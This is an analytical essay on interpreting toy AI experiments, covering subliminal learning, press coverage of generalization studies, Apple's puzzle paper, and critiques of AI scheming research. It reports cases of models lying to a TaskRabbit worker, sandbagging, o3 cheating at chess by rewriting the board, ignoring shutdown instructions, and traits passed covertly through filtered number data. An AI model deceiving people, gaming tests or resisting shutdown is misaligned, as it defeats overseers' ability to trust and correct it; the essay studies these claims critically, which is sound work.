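Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the language-model experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student is a copy of the same original model, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

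The theorem explains why this can happen if teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step, which changes its weights by $\Delta_T$ and lowers its loss on some task. The student starts from the same weights and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. To a first approximation, their outputs differ by $J\Delta_T$, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student minimises squared error, its own step is

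$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. Because the teacher's step lowered the loss on its task, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student never trained on the task.

A network with two weights, u and v, illustrates this. Its task output is u + v, its other output is u − 3v, and both models start with u = v = 0. Training raises the teacher's weights to 0.1 each, so its task output becomes 0.2 and its other output −0.2. The student is trained only to match the −0.2. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes u to −0.02 and v to 0.06, which raises the student's task output from 0 to 0.04, closer to the teacher's. This movement towards the teacher is not guaranteed if the student starts from different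 weights. If it starts at u = −0.5 and v = 0, its other output is −0.5, and the same kind of step towards −0.2 lowers its task output from −0.5 to −0.56, further from the teacher's.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran the handwritten-digit version of Cloud and colleagues' experiment 100 times. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on a digit, the student classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

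The theorem covers a single training step, but the student took hundreds. Kitkana and Arora found that 78% of the student's steps still pointed slightly towards better digit classification, though the alignment was tiny (an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 is perfect alignment). When they removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the theorem's mechanism causes the effect in the digit network. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the algebra to many steps and shows that the number of extra outputs limits how much the student can learn.

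### Does the theorem explain the language models?

The effect proved more fragile in language models than in the digit version, so the same mechanism may not operate in both. Early results had been consistent with a shared mechanism, since transfer mostly failed between different models. Nief and colleagues found this fragility in students fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The effect was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) as the fine-tuning, but in only 13% when the test had no system prompt.

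In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed a more specific mechanism, in which the teacher's instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector (a fixed set of values added to the model's activations) and fine-tuning gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the number lists, the students acquired almost none of the preference. The effect required an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately in their experiments, whereas plain gradient descent is enough in the digit network. This difference is a reason to doubt that the mechanism is the same at every stage in the two experiments.

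In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that several of these conditions aren't necessary. In a language model with 160 million parameters, the effect appeared with plain gradient descent on all the weights. They also varied what teacher and student had in common. Some published models that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to share them, so the researchers trained their own. The table covers students trained on number lists. It gives the share of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and the typical increase among those students:

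| Teacher and student | Exceeded every control | Median increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

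Subliminal learning is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, but it can also occur when they don't. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a direction when the starting weights are the same and doesn't cover other cases. Szablewski and colleagues' study of model organisms gave each student a different base model from its teacher to exclude subliminal learning, but this probably only reduces the effect.

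Transfer between different models presumably needs another explanation. Some preferences may be detectable in how often a teacher picks each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, and students of the same model still acquired 40–92% of the preference. In another family of models, they acquired only 5–36%. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed which animal models named as their favourite without using a teacher. They trained the models on uniformly random numbers and left selected numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same recipe.

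Most of this evidence comes from small models and harmless preferences. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student models' language ability.

### What a known mechanism predicts

If we know the conditions under which a mechanism operates, we can use it to make predictions about any system that meets them. The conditions of the theorem on subliminal learning don't include the number of weights, so we can apply it to large models without extrapolating from small ones. Suppose a frontier developer trains one copy of a model in a way that gives it an unwanted trait, then trains a second copy on the first one's outputs. If the first copy has moved only a little from the shared starting point, the second copy's first small step towards those outputs won't take it away from the trait, however carefully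 the developer filtered the text by meaning. A developer can act on that prediction, for example by generating the data with an unrelated model.

The prediction covers only the direction of the effect, not its size. All 100 of Kitkana and Arora's runs met the shared-weights condition, yet the students' accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%. Over many steps, other training data could also push the second copy in the opposite direction.

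We also can't learn from the mechanism how often real systems meet its conditions. That depends on how many developers train models on the outputs of closely related models, how often those related models have bad traits, and how far they have moved from the shared starting point. A risk estimate needs these facts about the industry as much as it needs the theorem, and experiments with digits or number lists can't provide them.

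A large model that lacks the small model's mechanism can still show the same behaviour for a different reason, as the transfer between unrelated models suggests, so the mechanism's absence doesn't prove safety either. Many toy results also have no known mechanism. Yadlowsky and colleagues did not study how their network produced its erratic predictions on sums of lines and waves, so nobody can yet say under what conditions a frontier model would fail in the same way.

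## How both sides of the risk debate use these papers

Most people learn about a toy experiment from a headline, a social media post or a citation in someone else's argument. Readers can check these secondhand accounts by finding the original paper and comparing which systems and tasks each writer along the way applied the result to, and how certain each writer was. If a later account covers more systems or tasks, or states the result with more certainty, someone has added a premise, and readers can ask what supports it. The same check works for claims that AI is dangerous and claims that it isn't.

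### From erratic curves to a "major blow"

The 2023 study found that a small transformer made erratic predictions on sums of lines and waves, and the finding was in the news within about a week. Business Insider reported that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything humans do, "looks like it suffered a major blow". The table shows the experiment, the finding and the reactions.

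| Step | System | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | One transformer with 9.5 million parameters, trained on lines and waves | Erratic predictions on some sums of the two |
| Introduction of the paper | "The models", "in the regimes studied" | "Limited evidence" that they generalize beyond their training data |
| Abstract | Transformers | "Various failure modes", even on "simple extrapolation tasks" |
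| Business Insider's summary | "The transformer technology behind AI" | "Isn't very good at generalizing" |
| Business Insider's conclusion | The whole field | "Clearly we are not close yet" to AGI |
| Pedro Domingos on X | Transformers | "Not the road to human-level intelligence" |

Yadlowsky and colleagues first broadened the wording in their abstract, where they left out "in the regimes studied" and wrote about transformers in general. Business Insider quoted that sentence accurately. Its article then took the largest step, from a weakness of transformers to a conclusion about how far away AGI is, without giving evidence for the premises in between.

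Business Insider mentioned near the end that the researchers had used "a GPT-2 scale model". A reader would naturally think of the 2019 language model, which is much larger and was trained on text. The network coped with uncommon wave frequencies and with sums in which one function dominated, yet the article said that transformers are bad at tasks that go "even remotely" beyond their training data.

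Considering the opposite result helps apply the same standard to both sides. In a later experiment, Kwon and colleagues trained a small transformer only on separate waves, and it predicted sums of waves well. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that AGI is near, so a failure on a similar task is no better evidence that AGI is far away.

### What the experts said

Domingos, a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington, told Business Insider that "we shouldn't get too crazy about imminent AGI". This is much milder than his post on X, where he wrote that "the truth is out". The study supports neither statement well, though he may have had good reasons for both.

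Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, asked why anyone was surprised, since it is a basic lesson of machine learning that the training data have to cover the test cases. He added that large language models work so well because their training text covers almost all the tasks we care about. If he is right, the weakness matters less in practice than the headline implied. But we can't tell from his remark or the experiment whether the training data cover the tasks needed to cause serious harm.

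Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out that the paper "isn't even about LLMs". He also wrote that it seemed to be the final straw that got many people to accept the limits of LLMs, adding "About time." He is right about the paper and may be right about the limits. But people who accept a true conclusion because of irrelevant evidence are likely to abandon it when they learn what the experiment was. Studies of actual language models would be better evidence for those limits.

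Sharon Zhou, whose company Lamini trains models for customers, didn't find the result troubling. She argued that a model can be very useful without generalizing far, because a company can train it further on whatever it needs to learn. She has a commercial interest in this view, but she identifies another missing premise, that nobody will extend the training data to cover the new task.

### The "brittle mirage" in the press

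In Zhao and colleagues' 2025 study of chain of thought, networks trained on letter puzzles failed on unfamiliar ones. This case is different because the researchers made the broad claim themselves. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* explained that they had trained a model from scratch on simple letter operations, then quoted their conclusion that "LLMs are not principled reasoners". Quoting that conclusion doesn't distort the paper, so comparing an article with the abstract isn't always enough, and readers also have to compare the abstract with the experiment.

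To illustrate "fluent nonsense", the researchers had cited a Google Gemini model that contradicted itself about whether 1776 was a leap year. When The Decoder's reporter tried the question, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. So the anecdote didn't describe the best models of the time, though one question about leap years is not evidence about the letter puzzles.

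VentureBeat called the toy networks "smaller LLMs" and wrote that performance collapses "even slightly outside" the training distribution. It also passed on advice for businesses, such as having experts check AI output in finance and health care. The advice is sensible, but we can't estimate from letter puzzles how often a chatbot makes mistakes in a financial analysis.

The article also cited the quick repair by fine-tuning as evidence that the models only match patterns. However, a network that merely lacked the meaning of a symbol would have recovered quickly too. Nor does the result test the pattern-matching view, because if fine-tuning had failed, people could have cited that as a sign of an even deeper limit.

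### Apple's puzzles

Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" tested frontier models of the time, so readers don't have to extrapolate from a tiny network to a large one. They need to check a different inference, the doubtful one from performance on a few puzzles to reasoning in general.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

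- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
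- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested several reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts per puzzle size. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limit. Versions of the models without written reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and worse on medium ones, and they also failed on large ones.

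Apple's researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In their limitations section, they called the puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". The paper's title reflects neither the uncertainty nor the narrow scope. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025), thought the title had attracted people who already considered LLMs overhyped, and that the paper got far more attention than it deserved.

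The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued since 1998 that neural networks break down outside their training data, did much to spread the paper. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he called it "pretty devastating" and wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that an AI program solved this puzzle in 1957. His argument therefore depends on how he defines AGI. If AGI requires only human-level performance, a failure that most people share doesn't rule a system out.

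Marcus reported in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that over 150,000 people had read his post and that The Guardian had published an adaptation with a headline about "puzzles a child can do". The models could also solve the small Tower of Hanoi puzzles that a child can solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but failed with eight, when it had to write out 255 moves without an error.

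### The rebuttals

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus objected that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mathematical errors, several of which Lawsen has corrected. That is a good reason not to cite the reply as an authority, but Lawsen's objections still have to be judged one by one.

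One objection was that the river-crossing puzzles had no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so a model that failed them had done nothing wrong. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version. They pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. The objection therefore removed some of the evidence without overturning the finding.

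Lawsen also argued that the models reached the token limit, or stopped early to keep their answers short. The limit was 64,000 tokens, and at about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take 41,000 and 13 take 82,000. The limit therefore explains failures with 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues have also dropped those cases. It can't explain failures with eight disks, which take only about 2,600 tokens. Stopping early doesn't explain those failures either, because the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 or 50.

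Perhaps small slips just add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes T moves without a mistake with probability p<sup>T</sup>, a formula that Lawsen also discusses. According to Marcus, Claude solved slightly under 80% of the seven-disk puzzles, which take 127 moves. At the same error rate per move, its success rate with eight disks would be about

$$0.8^{255/127} \approx 0.64$$

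or 64%, but it solved almost none. So the drop was steeper than a constant error rate would produce, which supports Shojaee and colleagues' view that something else went wrong.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct, though there were too few trials for a precise figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't demonstrate reasoning. Both points are reasonable because they address different questions. Writing a program doesn't show whether a model can follow a long procedure unaided. But a test of what harm a model could do should give it the tools it will actually have, which usually include the ability to run code.

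Apple also found that the models did no better when the prompt contained a procedure for solving the puzzle, which Marcus cites as a sign that they can't even follow instructions. Critics objected that the models already knew the procedure for Tower of Hanoi, so the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping. The procedure they supplied for that puzzle didn't help much either, but this is unsurprising because it is a trial-and-error search, which leaves the model to discover the right moves.

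Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both main objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 trials per puzzle. They asked for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time to rule out output length as the cause, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Continuing from the middle of a solution may, however, be harder than following the pattern from the start. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks upward and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

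Gemini did well on River Crossing once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. It easily handled the two-person boat. The models Apple tested had mostly failed at three pairs with that boat, so not all reasoning models share that failure. Gemini also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but this is easier than it sounds. Two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, over and over, which keeps every pair together and gets everyone across in 197 trips. The hardest cases for Gemini were four or five pairs with a three-person boat. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result with "over 100 agent pairs", since the tests stopped at 100.

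The finding that holds up is that several 2025 models could not reliably carry out certain long procedures in writing. Nobody showed that the barrier was fundamental. Lawrence Chan, in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), places the paper in a 60-year line of work in which researchers build a toy problem, show that current networks fail on it and conclude that neural networks are fundamentally limited. He found the paper sloppy and its claims too strong, but no more so than the average machine-learning conference paper. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that failures with eight disks were a poor guide to what later models could do.

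### Toy results in arguments for serious risk

People who argue that AI is dangerous also cite small experiments, and the first papers to do so were often careful. The 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization*, for example, clearly separates its demonstrations that the problem "can occur" from its "hypotheticals" about how it "could lead to catastrophic risk".

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use such results in a broader argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. (Chan also criticised Apple's paper.) They contrast goal misgeneralization with capability misgeneralization, in which a system simply becomes incompetent in new situations. They cite Langosco and colleagues' work with game-playing agents as an example of goal misgeneralization. They also repeat a conjecture from *Goal Misgeneralization*, which they label speculative, that goal misgeneralization led InstructGPT,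 an early OpenAI chatbot model, to answer questions about committing crimes.

Better abilities can make goal misgeneralization worse. Suppose a system plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring those results. Improving its predictions makes it more competent, but if the scoring is biased, it also becomes better at bringing about the wrong results.

An earlier version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Ngo posted on a forum, concludes that unless people take substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that humans would find very undesirable. Langosco and colleagues' agent that ran past the coin supports only the claim that this can happen. "Will likely" also requires reasons to think that large systems often learn unintended goals, that these goals are harmful, and that developers won't notice and correct them. Citing the coin agent alone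 for "will likely" makes the same kind of leap that Business Insider made.

Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, admitted that there was hardly any strong empirical evidence for the dangers that worried them most, such as an AI system that deceives its developers. They proposed to produce some by building models that misbehave, and ranked the results by how realistic the training is:

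1. A model misbehaves after researchers explicitly train or instruct it to. This shows only that it is able to.
2. The behaviour appears in a setup that makes it especially likely.
3. It appears in ordinary training.
4. It appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it.

Anyone who cites a model organism should say which of these levels it reached. According to the essay, the first level provides an existence proof, and only the most realistic experiments provide evidence about likelihood.

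Hubinger and colleagues also wanted the results to persuade AI companies and governments to act, for instance by pausing development if the dangers proved serious. They wrote that if misbehaving models were hard to build, this would be evidence that the problem is easier than they had expected. They deserve credit for saying so in advance. But difficulty building them would have been ambiguous evidence because, as they also noted, it may be too early to demonstrate some dangers in current models.

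Readers debated these aims in the comments on *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. One complained that researchers had already shown several kinds of misalignment, including in the coin agent, and that nobody cared. That complaint assumes that showing a problem is possible should be enough to make companies act. Another argued that experiments involving any "spoonfeeding", or help from the researchers in producing the behaviour, reveal little about what a model would do unaided. A third warned that the two aims could conflict, since a frightening demonstration may be easier to build than an informative one.

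### Lessons from talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, makes mistakes similar to those made in research on ape language. In the 1970s, many researchers believed that they had taught apes to use sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe, for example, signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute and stress that they take the risk of scheming seriously.

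Critics of research on AI scheming argue that much of the evidence is anecdotal, that many studies lack control conditions, and that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming and describe their results in exaggerated terms.

The best example of an anecdote used to argue that AI is dangerous is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, and lied to the worker about being blind. The story comes from OpenAI's report on the model, and The New York Times later used it in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website because GPT-4 couldn't browse. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't check what other hints the model got. Leaving out these details makes the case for danger look stronger,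 just as the phrase "GPT-2 scale" did for the case against it.

Their point about controls concerns studies of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In a well-known study, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after researchers told or trained them to. A simpler explanation is that models tend to follow instructions. In another study, models sometimes cheated at chess against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept the result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these might just be bad moves.

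They suggest retelling a scenario with harmless details to show why a theory is needed. If a model is told to complete a task and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes ignores the second instruction, this sounds like resistance to human control. But nobody worries if a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and sometimes recommends that one instead. The two results have the same form, so interpreting the first as resistance requires further evidence that the model was trying to stay switched on.

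Researchers who build such demonstrations can accept much of this and still reply that different studies need different controls. A study of how often a model misbehaves needs controls because researchers can get almost any behaviour by asking for it. But one success may be enough to show that a model could carry out a deception too elaborate to have happened by chance, and one violation is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. The reply is convincing for these narrower claims, but it doesn't justify citing the same demonstration as evidence of what models tend to do.

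The dispute about language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "pretending" and "willing" because a model can play many roles, as an actor can play a gangster without being one. Defenders answer that any definition of deception has to mention what the deceiver believes. They add that users mostly meet one role, the default assistant, so its apparent goals matter for safety even if the model could play others. A reader can evaluate a study without taking sides by restating the result as a description of the prompt and the output, then checking how much of the claim still follows.

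### One weakness, different conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions about risk from the claim that frontier models generalize poorly to situations unlike their training data. Even if the claim is true, each conclusion needs further support.

| Conclusion | What it must add |
|---|---|
| AI won't cause serious harm on its own any time soon | Such harm requires going beyond the training data, tools and human help can't make up for the weakness, and later models will share it |
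| Safety training will fail in new situations | The model's abilities carry over to those situations better than its safety training does, and other safeguards won't stop it |
| AI is too unreliable for important work | People will give it such work anyway and won't catch its mistakes in time |

Marcus draws two conclusions from Apple's puzzle results. He considers AGI from current models a remote prospect, and he wouldn't entrust "global infrastructure or the future of humanity" to a system that can't do arithmetic reliably. These views are compatible because a system too weak to seize control can still cause a disaster in a job it can't do. He adds that success on an easy test, such as the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, can mislead people into thinking a model has learned the general solution. People worried about AI risk make nearly the same point about safety tests.

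The first two conclusions conflict only if they are about the same situations. One commenter on the model organisms essay hoped that an AI system's "capability" would "fail before its morality". If it did, a model in an unfamiliar situation would become useless before it became dangerous. The worriers expect morality to fail first. The 2023 study can't show which order is right, because its network had no safety training to fail. The network's erratic predictions are an example of capability misgeneralization, so they don't support a claim about goals either.

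To compare the two, researchers would have to measure both in the same unfamiliar situations. They could train a model to do a task within a limit, such as never deleting a file, then change the situation and record whether it still does the task and whether it respects the limit. Only a model that did the task but broke the limit would support the worriers. If it broke the limit and also failed at the task, the result would fit the doubters' view better, though an incompetent model can still do harm by deleting the wrong file.

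### Changes of wording to look for

Any of these changes can be justified if the writer has other evidence for the stronger wording, but the writer should then cite that evidence.

| Wording that fits the experiment | Later wording | What the change assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "Did not" | "Cannot" | No other prompt, training data or model size would have helped |
| "This network" | "Transformers", "LLMs" or "AI" | The result doesn't depend on size, on training with text or on later stages of training |
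| "Limited evidence that it generalizes" | "Evidence that it doesn't generalize" | The tests would have revealed the ability if it existed |
| "May be tied to the training data" | "Is only repeating its training data" | Other explanations have failed |
| "Failed at long puzzles" | "Can't reason" | The puzzles measure reasoning in general |
| "Can misbehave" | "Does misbehave" or "will misbehave" | The conditions of the experiment are common in real use |
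| "Misbehaved after we told it to" | "Misbehaved" | It would have done the same without the instruction |
| "In 70% of our test prompts" | "70% of the time" | The test prompts resemble ordinary use |
| "The 2025 models we tested" | "AI models" | Newer models behave in the same way |

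## Deciding how far to change your mind

Even when a toy result is worded accurately, readers must decide how much it should change their view of frontier models. A short calculation helps, even with rough numbers. The claim and all the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a reader gives a 10% probability to the claim that, in unfamiliar situations, next year's frontier models will keep their skills but no longer stay within the limits that safety training taught them. Researchers then train a small network to do a task without crossing a limit, change the situation, and find that the network still does the task but crosses the limit.

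### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns the odds back into a probability, which here is 1/10.

Bayes' rule tells us how to update the odds after seeing a result:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{false})}$$

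The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the small network had a 0.9 chance of crossing the limit if the claim is true and a 0.6 chance if it is false. The ratio is 1.5, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, and the probability rises from 10% to 1.5/10.5, or about 14%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 claims like this one, 10 are true and 90 are false. The toy result would turn up for 9 of the true ones and 54 of the false ones, so 9 of the 63 claims with that result, or about 14%, would be true.

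The result is weak evidence because the network would probably have crossed the limit even if the claim were false (0.6). Small networks with narrow training break rules for many reasons that don't apply to frontier models. People who cite a toy result tend to consider how likely it is if their claim is true (0.9) and forget to ask how likely it is if the claim is false.

Now suppose researchers also find the effect at every size in a series and in a language model with realistic training. The chance of getting all these results might be 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The 0.6 allows for the fact that one of so many tests could easily miss a real effect. The ratio is 6, which raises the probability of the claim from 10% to 40%. This calculation starts again from 10% because 0.6 and 0.1 already take the first toy result into account.

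| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small network crosses the limit | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| The small network respects the limit | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% |
| The effect appears at every size and in a realistic model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |

A toy result changes the probability of harm by fewer percentage points than the probability of the premise it tests. If serious harm also requires several other things to go wrong, and there is a 20% chance that they all do when the premise is true, the toy result raises the probability of harm by this route from 2% to 2.9%.

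### If the result had come out the other way

The second row of the table follows from the first. If the claim is true, the network had a 0.9 chance of crossing the limit and so a 0.1 chance of respecting it. If the claim is false, those chances were 0.6 and 0.4. A reader who started at 10% should therefore have dropped to about 3% if the network had respected the limit.

The possible rises and falls in the reader's estimate have to balance when weighted by their probabilities. Before the experiment, the reader should give the network a 63% chance of crossing the limit (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6). The estimate therefore has a 63% chance of rising by 4.3 percentage points and a 37% chance of falling by 7.3, so the average change is zero. A reader who expects to be more worried whatever the result has made a mistake.

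Readers can use this to test their own reasoning. Suppose a worried reader would have dismissed a well-behaved network as "only a toy". That reader is treating good behaviour as equally probable whether or not the claim is true. Bad behaviour must then be equally probable too, so the ratio is 1 and seeing bad behaviour gives the reader no reason to change their mind. The same applies to doubters who cite a failure on a line plus a wave but would have dismissed a success.

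### When five papers count as one

Suppose five papers report the same toy result, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the papers are independent, the reader can multiply the ratios to get 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6, which raises a probability of 10% to 46%. Five weak papers would then count as stronger evidence than the whole series of tests on larger models.

But papers in the same line of work often share a premise. Perhaps all five use the same artificial task, and it is doubtful whether that task is a fair test. Say that if the claim is false, there is a 0.5 chance that the task itself drives every network over the limit, and otherwise each network has a 0.2 chance of crossing it. For one paper this gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, as before. For all five it gives

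$$0.5 + 0.5\times 0.2^5 \approx 0.5$$

Assume there is a 0.9 chance that the effect appears in all five papers if the claim is true. The ratio for the five together is then only 1.8, which raises the probability to 17%, compared with 14% for a single paper. Fifty such papers would still leave it at 17%. A sixth paper that used a different task and did not rely on the doubtful premise would have a ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and raise the probability from 17% to 47%.

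Experiments on several models can also share a premise. Balesni and colleagues tested four language models on pairs of invented facts, and all four failed when they did not write out their reasoning. But the failures were not independent, because all four models had learned the facts from the same artificial data.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers commonly measure emergent misalignment with a single misalignment rate, which depends on the AI model that grades the answers, the cutoff for a bad answer and the choice of questions. A loss of ability can also be counted as a change in behaviour. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned a small model on several harmless datasets and found emergent misalignment by the usual method. When they read the answers themselves, they saw that the method had overestimated the effect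 by counting types of answer that didn't fit the definition.

The single rate still has some use, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also reports that it captures the broad size of the effect reasonably well. But if the method inflates the rate in one paper, it probably does so in the others. Readers should therefore check whether the papers share a task, dataset, model family or grading method before multiplying their ratios. This list may be incomplete, because König and colleagues warn that research on a small compute budget relies on "hidden and sometimes untestable assumptions".

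### Where the probabilities can come from

Control experiments give the best estimate of how likely a result is if a claim is false. One such claim is that a model turns broadly bad because its training data were malicious. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes models fine-tuned on harmless preferences, some about aesthetics and some about excrement. On questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. An earlier paper reported 4.0% after training on explicitly misaligned code. A rate of about 5% is therefore hardly more probable with malicious data than without it, so the likelihood ratio for this claim is close to 1.

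The comparison is rough because the rates come from different experiments. A much higher rate in GPT-4o can still be good evidence, given the secure-code control in the original study. A control can also reveal an explanation nobody had thought of. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length largely explained why misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples. Such a recovery would suggest that the problem is shallow, but once the researchers removed the length difference, the models could become misaligned again and again.

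Readers can also make their own predictions. After reading a paper's methods and before looking at its results, they can write down how probable each outcome would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The second probability is much harder to estimate honestly once they know the result.

Such predictions should rarely be confident. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 experts in language processing which of two research ideas had worked better in published tests. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than a coin toss. An AI system the researchers had trained on past results got 29 right. The pairs were deliberately difficult and few, but the result is a reason to avoid assigning probabilities like 0.95 and 0.05 to an experiment's outcome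 on intuition alone.

Newer AI models can help with some predictions. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five frontier models could predict the effect of 269 changes to machine-learning programs on the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions explained only half of the variation in the outcomes. Every model underestimated the large effects. The direction may have been fairly easy to guess, because half of the changes were meant to make the score worse.

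Forecasting misbehaviour is harder. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well forecasters could predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given type of bad behaviour, such as flattery or deception. The score is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Frontier models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and a forecaster built for the purpose scored 0.80.

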